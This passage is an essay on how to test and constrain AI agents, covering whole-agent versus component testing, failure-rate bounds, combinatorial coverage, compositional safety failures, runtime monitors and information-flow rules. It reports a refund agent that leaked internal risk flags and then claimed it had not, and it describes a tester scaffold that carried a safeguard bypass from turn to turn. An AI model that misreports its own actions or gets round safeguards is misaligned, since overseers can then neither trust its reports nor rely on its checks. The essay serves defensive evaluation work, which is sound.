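Each institute built its own test system and ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 720 runs across both institutes. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test system. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked who the supplier was and what it charged, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's system, two of the models did this task correctly in all ten runs but broke at least one safety criterion each time.

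The refund task produced a failure that would be hard to find by testing any single part of the agent. The agent read the company's policy, verified the customer's identity and noted in its reasoning that it must not disclose internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message that listed the flags, including a "critical" risk level, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. The model would probably have passed a component test of whether it understood the policy. But the study included no component tests, so it cannot show how many of its failures such tests would have missed.

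Because two teams built the same tasks separately, the results also give some idea of how much depends on the scaffold and test environment.

| Tasks and model | Fully correct, Singapore's system | Fully correct, Korea's system | Fully safe, Singapore's system | Fully safe, Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six, model A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Singapore's six, model B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
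| Singapore's six, model C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 47% |
| Korea's six, model A | 71% | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| Korea's six, model B | 75% | 67% | 60% | 53% |
| Korea's six, model C | 65% | 50% | 37% | 38% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce scores, and correctness did vary widely, with model B falling from 58% to 35% on identical tasks. Safety scores changed by at most eight percentage points, and model B was the safest in every column. This would be surprising if safety depended so completely on the configuration that nothing carried over from one to another. The two systems did share the basic loop, the grading model and the criteria, among other things, and averages over six tasks can hide differences on individual tasks. Even so, a team with only Singapore's results could have guessed Korea's safety scores fairly well.

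### How many clean runs are enough

Model B was fully safe in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's system. The calculation that gave about 300 runs for a 1% failure rate works for any rate p, and shows how much this result proves. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n clean runs drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

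For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Sixty clean runs therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 5%. Korea's system, which had one unsafe run in 60, is consistent with that. To bound the rate at 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 clean runs of one configuration. At the prices Bhardwaj reports, from three cents to $15 a run, this costs between $90 and $45,000. Testing all 1,024 versions of the company's assistant this way would take about three million runs. A 0.1% limit is still loose for payments, because an office that handles 1,000 invoices a week could pay the wrong account about once a week.

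The figure of 3,000 also assumes that no run fails. If one does, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs roughly 4,700 runs to reach 0.1%. If the team fixes the fault instead, the agent has a new configuration, and on a strict reading of the whole-agent view the team must start counting again from zero.

Defenders can fairly reply that anyone who wants to bound a failure rate by observation needs just as many runs. A component tester who reports a rate below 0.1% after fewer runs has made assumptions about how the parts combine, and those assumptions are what is in dispute. The company also doesn't have to test all 1,024 configurations. It can test the five that most customers want and refuse to sell the others, as makers of many safety-critical products do with untested combinations.

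A company can also collect runs from real work. If a person approves every payment at first, the company can count how often the assistant tries to pay the wrong account, and 3,000 invoices may take only a few weeks. Anthropic recommends monitoring agents after release because real users do things that test authors did not foresee, but it warns that problems then reach users before the developer knows of them. Human approval removes much of that danger for payments, but it does so by changing a permission. The assistant that later pays without asking is a different configuration by this view's own standard.

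### Dangers that the tasks never reach

The 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of task the team ran, so testing the assistant on three thousand genuine invoices gives no bound on how often it mishandles forged ones.

Even a task designed to test a danger may never expose the agent to it. Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion as not applicable when the agent never took the relevant step. If the agent sends no email, for example, there is no email to check for leaks. These cases made up 0% to 19% of the safety criteria, with the highest share for model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's system. In another run, an agent had to summarise software issues that contained secrets, but it read only their titles. The grading model counted this as safe handling, but a human reviewer disagreed because the agent had never seen the secrets it was supposed to protect. An agent that looks safe only because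 it is incompetent can therefore become unsafe when an upgrade makes it competent.

A test of safeguards also has to include the tools an attacker would use. OpenAI describes how testers from the UK institute used Codex to build their own scaffold, which carried a method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards from one turn to the next and applied it to every malicious request. Testing the complete agent only against someone typing simple prompts would not cover this kind of attack.

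People who test the whole agent can answer part of this by reporting how often each danger arose, as Baek and colleagues did. They can also base tasks on real failures. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks of this kind, and argues that early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small set to detect. This works for faults that have already occurred, but it is much less useful for detecting a rare theft that no customer has yet suffered.

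### Finding the part at fault

Suppose a whole-agent test does include the forged invoice, and the agent pays the forger. The result shows that version 5 is unsafe, but not whether to change the reader, the memory store, the payment step or the standing instructions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that an ordinary program stops with an error, whereas an agent can fail silently because of a bad decision many steps earlier. Here the bad decision came three weeks earlier, in a different session. A test that starts each run with a fresh memory would not reproduce the failure.

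The usual reply is that the team can read the trajectory, the record of what the agent did in a run. Anthropic does not accept a score until someone has looked into the test and read some of these records, which show whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. This takes time. Rechecking one record in ten, as the two institutes did, would mean reading 300 records for 3,000 runs. Once the team suspects one part, it can also test that part alone, as the researchers on the neuroscience pipeline did when they inserted correct inputs halfway through. People who favor testing only the complete agent can accept this without contradiction, because they are using the component test to find a fault, not to approve a release.

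The repair is harder for advocates of testing only the complete agent to deal with. Suppose the team changes the memory store so that it no longer accepts new bank details from an invoice, and also corrects a spelling mistake in the description of the calendar tool. Each change creates a new configuration. Few people would repeat all 3,000 runs because of the spelling mistake, but most would want at least some new runs after the memory change. A team that treats the two changes differently is relying on something other than tests of the complete agent to judge which parts each change can affect.

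## The case for testing each addition with the parts it affects

A team can take a middle approach between testing only the parts and testing only the complete agent. Whenever it adds or changes a part, it tests that part together with the existing parts it can affect, as Kohl and colleagues recommend, and keeps its old results for the rest.

Engineers worked out the same idea for ordinary programs. Leung and colleagues proposed drawing a "firewall" around a changed module to mark the part of the system where the change may have introduced new errors. In their experiment, tests chosen this way found every error that a full retest found, using 35% of the test cases.

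It is hard to decide where to draw the firewall. A basic firewall includes the components one level away from the change. White, Jaber and Robinson (2005), in *Utilization of extended firewall for object-oriented regression testing*, looked at programs in which data travels further, so testing only the immediate neighbours may miss a fault. The forged account number travels this way, from an email to the invoice reader, to memory and then to the payment step. If the team draws a firewall around the new payment tool and stops at memory, it will probably test with an ordinary supplier record, and the test will pass.

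The simplest way to test an addition is to run the same requests with and without it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) did this for skills, which are reusable written procedures that an agent can load for a task. The skills were harmless in themselves, and the tools and environments stayed the same. Of 151 runs that were safe without a skill, 50 became unsafe with one, although in 24 of these the agent never completed the harmful goal. Agents vary between runs, so a few of the 151 might have become unsafe if repeated without a skill, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a change in a third of them.

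Such tests don't have to run a whole job. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend "behavioural evaluations", which check one observable action, such as whether a coding agent asks a question when a request is vague. They compare these to integration tests. They run them in batches because a single run is too noisy to justify blocking a change, and they also keep the end-to-end tests.

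### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing interactions would be impractical if most failures needed eight or nine conditions at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions real failures needed. For example, a failure that occurs in a microwave oven only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes needs two conditions.

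Kuhn and colleagues compared 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions to appear. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of failures. No failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six conditions. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, reports the same limit for thousands of later failure reports.

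It is therefore reasonable to test small combinations and ignore large ones, but testing only pairs is not enough. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but offers no guarantee. Of the programs reviewed, the one most like an agent planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Testing all pairs found over 80% of the errors in its planning but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

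Kuhn and colleagues also say that the method suits programs whose variables take only a few values each and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. An agent meets neither condition very well. Its main input is text, which can take far more than a few values, and the theft in the accounts office happens only if the forged invoice arrives before the genuine one. The finding is best used for choosing which parts to switch on together, and the choice of tasks is a separate problem.

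### Six configurations instead of 1,024

Testers who use this finding don't need a separate test for each pair of settings, because each configuration contains many pairs. A table of configurations that includes every pair at least once is called a covering array. In NIST's example with four on/off options, five configurations cover every pair, while a full test would take 16.

For the company's ten optional tools, six are enough. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the recipe. With N configurations, the largest number of on/off options whose pairs can all appear is

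k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five configurations can handle C(4, 3) = 4 options, and six can handle C(5, 3) = 10. Call the tools A to J:

| Configuration | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

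Each tool is on in three of the last five configurations, and no two tools are on in the same three. Any two sets of three chosen from five must overlap, so every pair of tools is on together at least once. Because the two sets differ, each tool in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in configuration 1.

The saving grows with the number of tools, since ten configurations would cover every pair among 126 tools. But to bound the failure rate at 0.1% in each of the six configurations, the team still needs about 18,000 runs in total without a failure, which would cost between $540 and $270,000 at the prices Bhardwaj reports.

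The configurations in the table cover every pair of settings, but none has more than six tools on, so the version with all ten never runs. Of the 120 possible sets of three tools, 30 are never on together, including A, B and J. If A reads invoices, B saves supplier details and J makes payments, the team will never test the combination that lets the agent pay the forger.

Adding the all-on version as a seventh configuration would test those three tools together, but it might hide the problem. If another tool confirms new bank details with the supplier by email, the all-on version behaves safely, but a customer who buys the other three tools without it is exposed. That failure depends on four settings, with three tools on and one off. With ten tools, twelve configurations are enough to cover every on/off combination of any three, but not necessarily of any four. With only five parts, a team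 can run all 32 combinations, as *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did to measure ability.

### Testing two additions in four configurations

A covering array is a plan for finding failures, but showing that an interaction caused one takes a more careful comparison. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often two updates that are acceptable separately become unsafe together. In their example, one update adds Bob to the people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds an account to memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use that account.

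The researchers were studying agents that rewrite their own parts, but the same test works when people make the changes. They took one user request and two updates to different kinds of component, such as a memory entry and a tool, and ran the request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. The environment and the rest of the agent stayed the same. Every run used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that is well behind today's best.

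They called each set of four runs a panel. A panel was eligible only if the original agent was safe, and if the agent with each update alone was also safe and still did what the user asked. They counted a compositional failure when the agent broke a safety rule only with both updates present. They also required evidence from the tool calls, their arguments or the resulting state changes that the combination caused the violation. Nobody attacked the agent in any of these runs.

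| Benchmark | Panels | Eligible | Unsafe only with both updates | Share of eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

These rates differ so much mainly because the panels differ. The AgentDojo tests used 60 variants of one request, which asked a banking assistant to calculate a refund. Every panel paired the same new tool with either a single memory entry or one of nine prompt changes. All 22 failures therefore involve that tool, and the 14% rate is weak evidence about other tools or tasks. Agent-SafetyBench had only 2 failures in 11 panels, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

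Agent Security Bench has the broadest coverage, with agents for ten lines of work, including finance, law and medicine. The tool update gave each agent a powerful capability, such as managing credentials or shutting down a system, and the researchers left out four tasks whose wording might have authorised its use. They had already rejected 61 of 235 sets of updates for failing on the task they came from, which helps explain why 91% of the panels were eligible.

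The ineligible panels support the case for simpler tests. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 panels were ineligible because the original agent was unsafe, or because one update alone was unsafe or spoiled the task. A team could have found all of these problems without testing any pair of updates.

Some apparent interactions could also be chance. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs in every configuration, and each configuration is run once, about 2% of eligible panels would show three safe runs and an unsafe one even though the updates didn't interact. That is more than the 1.5% on Agent Security Bench, so the evidence from tool calls and changes of state matters a great deal there. A team without time to read so many records could instead repeat each configuration and compare rates.

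Zhang and colleagues then tested sets of three updates. Each set has eight configurations, since each update can be present or absent, and a set was eligible only if the agent stayed safe and useful in the seven that lacked at least one update. With all three present, the agent became unsafe in 15 of 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible sets, too few to analyse. A team that had tested every pair would have approved all 18 failing sets, which is direct evidence against stopping at pairs.

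### The test applied to memory and payment

The two additions to compare in the accounts assistant are the payment tool and the memory store, which accepts bank details from invoices. The test task has two sessions, one with a forged invoice and the other with a genuine invoice for $480. Suppose that staff keep their own list of suppliers' bank details, which the assistant uses when it has no memory store.

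| Memory store | Payment tool | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | A person pays the genuine invoice from the staff's list | Safe |
| On | Off | Memory holds the forger's account, but a person pays from the staff's list | Safe |
| Off | On | The assistant pays the genuine invoice from the staff's list | Safe |
| On | On | The assistant pays $480 into the forger's account | Unsafe |

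A team that only wants to know whether to release version 5 could run just the last row. The other rows help find the cause of a failure, which tests of the complete agent did not do well. They show that the payment tool works with a trustworthy list, so the team should look at what memory supplies.

The result depends on how the team defines safety. The table counts only money sent to the wrong account as unsafe. If the team also forbids storing bank details that nobody has confirmed, the assistant already fails with memory alone. The panel is then ineligible, and the team finds the fault at version 2 without testing a pair.

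The two sessions also have to share a memory, or all four rows will be safe.

To test a repair, the team has to reproduce the failure. *Chronicle* (2026) warns that rerunning an agent rarely produces the same sequence of events. Models can give different output even at the setting that should remove randomness, the tools may read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. The paper proposes replaying a recorded run and changing one component while everything else stays fixed. The team could replay the session with the genuine invoice, swap in a memory store that refuses unconfirmed details, and see whether the payment still goes to the forger.

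### Counting the combinations

Four configurations are manageable for one pair, but a working agent accumulates parts. Zhang and colleagues sort them into three types: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. They call each version of a part a state, so one memory entry is a state, and so is one wording of the standing instructions. If type c has n_c states, the number of combinations that take states from at least two types, with no more than one from each, is

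|Ω| = Σ_S Π_{c∈S} n_c

where S runs over every set of two or more types. With ten states of each type, there are three ways to choose two types and 10 × 10 combinations for each choice, which makes 300. Taking one state from all three types adds 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, for a total of 1,300.

A new memory entry can join any of the ten prompts or none, and any of the ten tools or none. Leaving out the case where it joins nothing, it adds

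(1 + 10) × (1 + 10) − 1 = 120

combinations. If the team tried each of these on ten tasks, ten times per task, a single memory entry would cost 12,000 runs. With 20 states of each type, one more entry would add 440 combinations.

Even this count is too low for an agent that has several memory entries in its prompt at once. The formula never combines two states of the same type, so it leaves out cases where two memory entries are harmful only in combination. Other researchers have found such failures.

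### Keeping a map of interactions

Zhang and colleagues keep a map of the interactions that seem possible and check only those. The map is a hypergraph, in which one link, called a hyperedge, can join any number of points. An ordinary graph joins points only in pairs, so it cannot represent a failure that needs three parts. Each point is a component state, and each hyperedge joins states that might act together and come from at least two types. Some hyperedges record interactions that have occurred in a run, while others are predicted.

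When someone adds a state, the system updates only the map's nearby region:

1. It uses the record of how the update came about to find related states already on the map, then collects everything within three steps of them.
2. It combines the new state with these neighbours to propose new hyperedges, following patterns of interaction already on the map.
3. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the states involved and discards combinations that seem implausible. The rest go onto the map as predictions.
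4. While the agent works, a monitor tracks which states are active. Once every state in a hyperedge is active in the same decision, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect, and blocks it if it is unsafe.

In the accounts assistant, one hyperedge might join the invoice reader, the stored bank details and the payment tool. The checker would run when the assistant was about to pay an account whose number it had saved to memory from an invoice, but not when it was only reading an invoice.

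The researchers compared this with checking every action and with two other published methods. *SHE* (2026) revises an agent's safety rules using records of its past runs and re-evaluates the whole scaffold after each change. HarnessLens, from *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), tests each change on selected tasks, starting with those linked to the runs that prompted the change and then adding tasks with similar goals, constraints or tools. If the change looks promising, HarnessLens runs some tasks it hasn't used before, giving priority to groups that its earlier selection left out.

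| Method | Failures left on AgentDojo (of 157) | Failures left on Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Failures left on Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 22 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.5–139.5 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77.1–137.8 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17.4–33.8 |
| Hypergraph | 2 | 0 | 1 | 19.8–32.5 |

The hypergraph stopped 40 of the 43 failures and sent 20% to 34% of actions to the checker. It needed 82 to 185 test runs for each update, compared with 260 to 1,200 for SHE. The agent completed the user's task at least as often as under any of the other three methods.

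The size of the neighbourhood affects how many failures get through and how many actions need checking. On AgentDojo, with a limit of three steps, two failures got through and 34% of actions needed checking. With a limit of two steps, four failures got through. With a limit of four, two still got through, and the share of actions that needed checking rose to 48%.

These results are good, but the experiment was easier than working in an accounts office would be. The checker applied the same safety criterion that the researchers used to score each benchmark. A company has to write its own criterion, and a checker that looks only for payments above $500 will approve the $480 theft even if the map is accurate. The monitor also works by stopping actions in progress, so the results don't show how useful the same map would be for choosing tests to run before release.

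### Which permissions to add last

The number of interactions is the same whatever order the team adds the parts in. The tenth part joins nine others, so it brings nine new pairs and 36 new sets of three, whether it is a calendar or a payment tool. But the order changes how much harm a fault can do while the team is still looking for it. Adding the payment tool first means every later mistake puts money at risk, while adding it last lets the team test how the other parts interact when the worst result is a wrong record or a bad draft. Permissions that the company cannot easily reverse, or that reach people outside it, should therefore come late, as email and payment do in the six versions.

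With this approach, a fault in an early part may stay hidden until the team adds the dangerous permission. The team can avoid much of this delay by giving the assistant, from version 1, a stand-in payment tool that records the account number but moves no money. It can then test memory and payment together at version 2. Replacing the stand-in with the real tool also changes the model's prompt less than adding a new tool would.

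A part that looks minor can be a serious addition if the agent already has wide permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. The organisation using it gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The example shows why a team should base the amount of testing on what the whole agent can do, not only on what the new tool does.

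The six agencies recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce them. They also want evaluations to vary the tools, the models and the agent's access to resources. An agent that handles payments might first prepare them for a person to send, then send them after a person approves, then pay up to $50 without approval, and finally up to $500. Passing the evaluation for one phase should unlock only the next phase, and only for the configuration that passed.

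The team can set each payment limit based on the test results. About 300 clean runs put the rate of wrong payments below 1%, so with a $50 limit the expected loss is at most 50 cents per payment. Raising the limit to $500 while keeping the same maximum expected loss requires a rate below 0.1%, or about 3,000 clean runs. This holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, including forged invoices. The rate could still rise in real use, because a forger who finds a method that works will repeat it.

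### Interactions nobody chose to test

The weakness of this view is that a person or program has to identify a possible interaction before the team can test it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, two of which involved interactions.

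One change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn too, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. The bug arose from the interaction between the code that manages the prompt, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. It got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions, and finding the cause took over a week.

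Another change added a line to the standing instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the line had made the agent's code worse.

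These faults affected quality, not safety, and end-to-end tests missed them too, so they don't favour testing only the complete agent. They show how easily a team can leave the condition that matters, such as an hour's pause, out of its tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations after every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, which comes close to a full retest for that component.

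Published safety tests also have gaps. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model list plausible sequences of tool calls and ways each could go wrong, such as sending money to an account number that had changed since an earlier step. They turned three existing benchmarks into short lists of safety rules and added them to the agent's instructions. The agent still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases, and the share rose as they generated more cases. Some of these failures may have come from agents ignoring a relevant rule rather than from gaps in the benchmarks, especially since the main experiments used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini. But the method can produce cases similar to the forged invoice without anyone at the company having to think of them.

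Automatic searches for risky combinations raise many false alarms. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a scan of pairs of individually safe skills in a public registry. Human reviewers judged only about 18% of a sample of the flagged combinations to be real risks. That still implies about 14,000 real risks in the registry, but a team would have to sort through four or five false alarms to find each one. In the same study, the model complied with the same request most often when it had no skills installed. A dangerous combination makes an action possible, but the model may still not take it.

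Another approach is to use the changed agent's behaviour to decide what to test first. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divides a test set into groups of similar tasks and runs a few from each group on the new version. It compares the logs with those of the old version and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have become worse at them. The team can then test the highest-ranked groups first, without having to predict how the change will interact with other parts. The ranking was better than a random order for agents that repair code, but the method covers changes to prompts and models, not new tools, and it can only choose among existing tests.

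In Zhang and colleagues' system, the choice of what to check depends partly on Qwen3-8B, a smaller language model than the one it helps to protect. If this filter classifies a harmful combination as implausible, the monitor has no hyperedge for it and never sends it to the checker. Checking every action stopped at least two of the three failures that the hypergraph let through, so choosing what to check probably caused some of the loss. An attacker could make this worse, because the filter reads the contents of the component states, which in the accounts office may include text from a forger's email.

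A team can estimate how many harmful combinations its filter misses by testing a random sample of those it discards. If the team tests 300 and none fails, probably fewer than about 1% of the discarded combinations are harmful, provided the tests would have exposed the harm. For an agent with 1,300 combinations, there could still be about ten harmful ones among those discarded.

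## The case for restricting combinations instead of predicting them

No practical amount of testing will find every harmful combination, so some engineers prefer to design the agent so that the harmful action cannot happen, whatever the model does and whichever parts are present. In the accounts office, a gate, which is a short piece of code in front of the payment tool, could block payments to any account number that nobody has confirmed with the supplier. The forged invoice would then fail in every configuration, including those the team never tested.

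The team can also use a script to check that the gate refuses unconfirmed accounts, instead of running each configuration thousands of times to learn how often the model would pay a forger. It still has to check that every tool that can move money goes through the gate, but that work grows with the number of tools rather than the number of combinations.

### Rules that survive combination

The argument works only if a rule still holds after the parts are joined, which depends on the kind of rule. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system by the set of all its possible runs, or traces. A trace property is a rule that each trace satisfies or violates on its own, and the system satisfies it if every trace does. For example, if a gate enforces the rule "no payment above $500" and remains the only route to the bank, adding a memory store or a planning step cannot break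 the rule.

A trace property can also cover several actions. An assistant that splits a $501 invoice into two payments of $250.50 obeys the limit both times, but a gate that keeps a running total for each supplier would stop the second payment. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. A monitor can enforce that ban using only a record of the current run.

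Secrecy is different because checking it can require comparing runs. Suppose an assistant has one tool that reads a confidential price list and another that sends email. It reads the list, then writes to a supplier, "Let's talk on Thursday." A tester can't tell from this run alone whether the email gives away anything about the prices. It does if the assistant would have proposed Friday had the prices been different, but not if it would have written the same email whatever the list contained.

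Clarkson and Schneider call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty, because it applies to a whole set of traces. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. If T is the set of a system's traces, then

∀ t ∈ T, ∃ t′ ∈ T: t′ has no secret inputs, and public(t′) = public(t)

In words, for every run there must be another possible run with the same public events and no secret inputs.

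Even a change that only narrows what a system does can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Suppose this system is replaced with one that always outputs the secret bit. Each run of the new system was already a possible run of the old one, so every trace property of the old system still holds, but the output now reveals the secret.

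Joining two systems can break secrecy too. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including Daryl McCullough, 1996) shows this with two machines. Machine A handles any number of secret messages, sends the public signal "stop", and then outputs "odd" or "even" to match the number of secret messages. The output reveals nothing about the secret messages people put in, because A can also produce its own, so either answer is always possible. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

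When the machines are connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and A's "stop" ends both counts, every message between them adds one to each count. If no secret message has come from outside, the counts are equal and the two outputs match. So if one machine outputs "odd" and the other "even", anyone who can read both outputs knows that somebody outside has sent a secret message. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that a combination of slightly leaky systems can leak a great deal.

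McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects later public behaviour. Machine B fails this, because one more secret message just before "stop" changes its answer. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, showed that restrictive systems remain restrictive when joined. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that joined systems also keep noninterference if there is no feedback between them, and gave a method of combining systems that preserves it when there is feedback, as there is throughout an agent's loop.

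These theorems are hard to apply to an agent that contains a language model. Anything in the prompt can affect the model's next output, so nobody can promise that a secret in the prompt will leave the model's public behaviour unchanged. Designers therefore treat everything the model produces after a secret enters the prompt as secret. This rule is cruder, but they can check it on a single run. It is also stricter than secrecy requires, since it blocks the email about Thursday even if the price list had no effect on the email.

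### From a hazard to a rule

To decide which rules to enforce, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method common in aviation. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to machine learning, STPA treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. This makes it suitable for the forged invoice case, where every component worked.

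Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools to list events, change an event and send email. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. No attacker is involved. The analysis goes as follows:

1. List the people the agent affects. Here they are the user and the other people invited to the user's events.
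2. Write down what each of them values, and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is disclosure. The others value timely notice, so another is finding out late.
3. Work out which behaviour could cause each loss, such as including private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. Emails must contain only essential details of the event, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. The agent must also notify every other attendee promptly of a change.
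5. Turn each requirement into a specification that code can check. Each email must exclude data that is private to its recipient, and anything derived from private data must be at least as private. Each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same inversion to frontier AI, turning each hazardous state into a constraint that forbids the system from ever entering it.

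Code can check these specifications only if it knows which data is private. Doshi and colleagues want every tool labeled with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, which has only optional hints of this kind. Software outside the model would then intercept each tool call. It would block private data from entering an email, require the notices after a change, let the first notice to each attendee go out without confirmation, and ask the user when a label was "unsure".

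To check the design, Doshi and colleagues described it in Alloy, a modelling language with an analyser that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a run that leaked private data without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The check covered only the design's logic and involved no real language model, and they had not yet built the enforcement software.

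The rule that requires emails is also harder to enforce than the ban. A gate can block every other action until the agent has sent the emails, but if the agent stops working before then, nobody learns about the change.

The same analysis works for the accounts office. Suppliers value being paid, the loss is a payment to somebody else, and the cause is paying into an account that nobody has confirmed. The gate therefore has to block payments to unconfirmed accounts. For this to work, the invoice reader has to mark the new account number as untrusted, and memory has to keep that mark for as long as it stores the number, so that the gate can read it three weeks later.

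### Authorising a chain of tools

Many permission systems check tool calls one at a time. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each call may look harmless while the whole trajectory is unsafe. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorising the whole set of tools before a session starts. In its example, a file reader and a web client each pass their own security checks, but together they can send an internal document to an outside server.

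Each tool carries a written policy, and the system combines the policies by taking the strictest value of each field:

- secrecy level: C = max Cᵢ, on a scale from public to restricted
- ban on sending data outside: φ = max φᵢ, where 1 means the data must stay inside
- permitted network zones: Z = ∩ Zᵢ
- longest session: τ = min τᵢ

The system rejects the set if it includes a tool that sends data outside and either φ = 1 or C is "confidential" or higher. It also rejects the set if no network zone is left. Each operation can only tighten the result, so adding a tool never loosens it. Someone reviewing a new tool can therefore start from the result already approved for the others.

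The calculation still has to cover the whole set of tools, not just pairs. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

A second phase tracks the data that the agent opens. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries staff salaries. The query succeeds but permanently raises the session's secrecy level. When the agent then tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

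Schneider and colleagues tested the first phase on 32 tools with 16 policies. The default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the most secret data in the session, rejected 95 of 120 pairs of policies and 535 of 560 sets of three. A looser mode without that requirement rejected 51 pairs and 339 sets of three. These counts include many combinations that nobody would want, so they don't measure how much useful work is lost. But the policy for sending email was incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so these policies would rule out version 4 of the accounts assistant.

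Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a user can report a wrongly blocked chain and have the policy corrected, but nobody can undo an unsafe chain. This is a good argument about leaks, but the system would do little about the forged invoice, because the policies record how secret data is, not how trustworthy it is. If supplier records are confidential and the payment tool counts as sending data outside, the system blocks every payment, including legitimate ones. If the payment tool counts as internal, the system allows the $480 payment to the forger.

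### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

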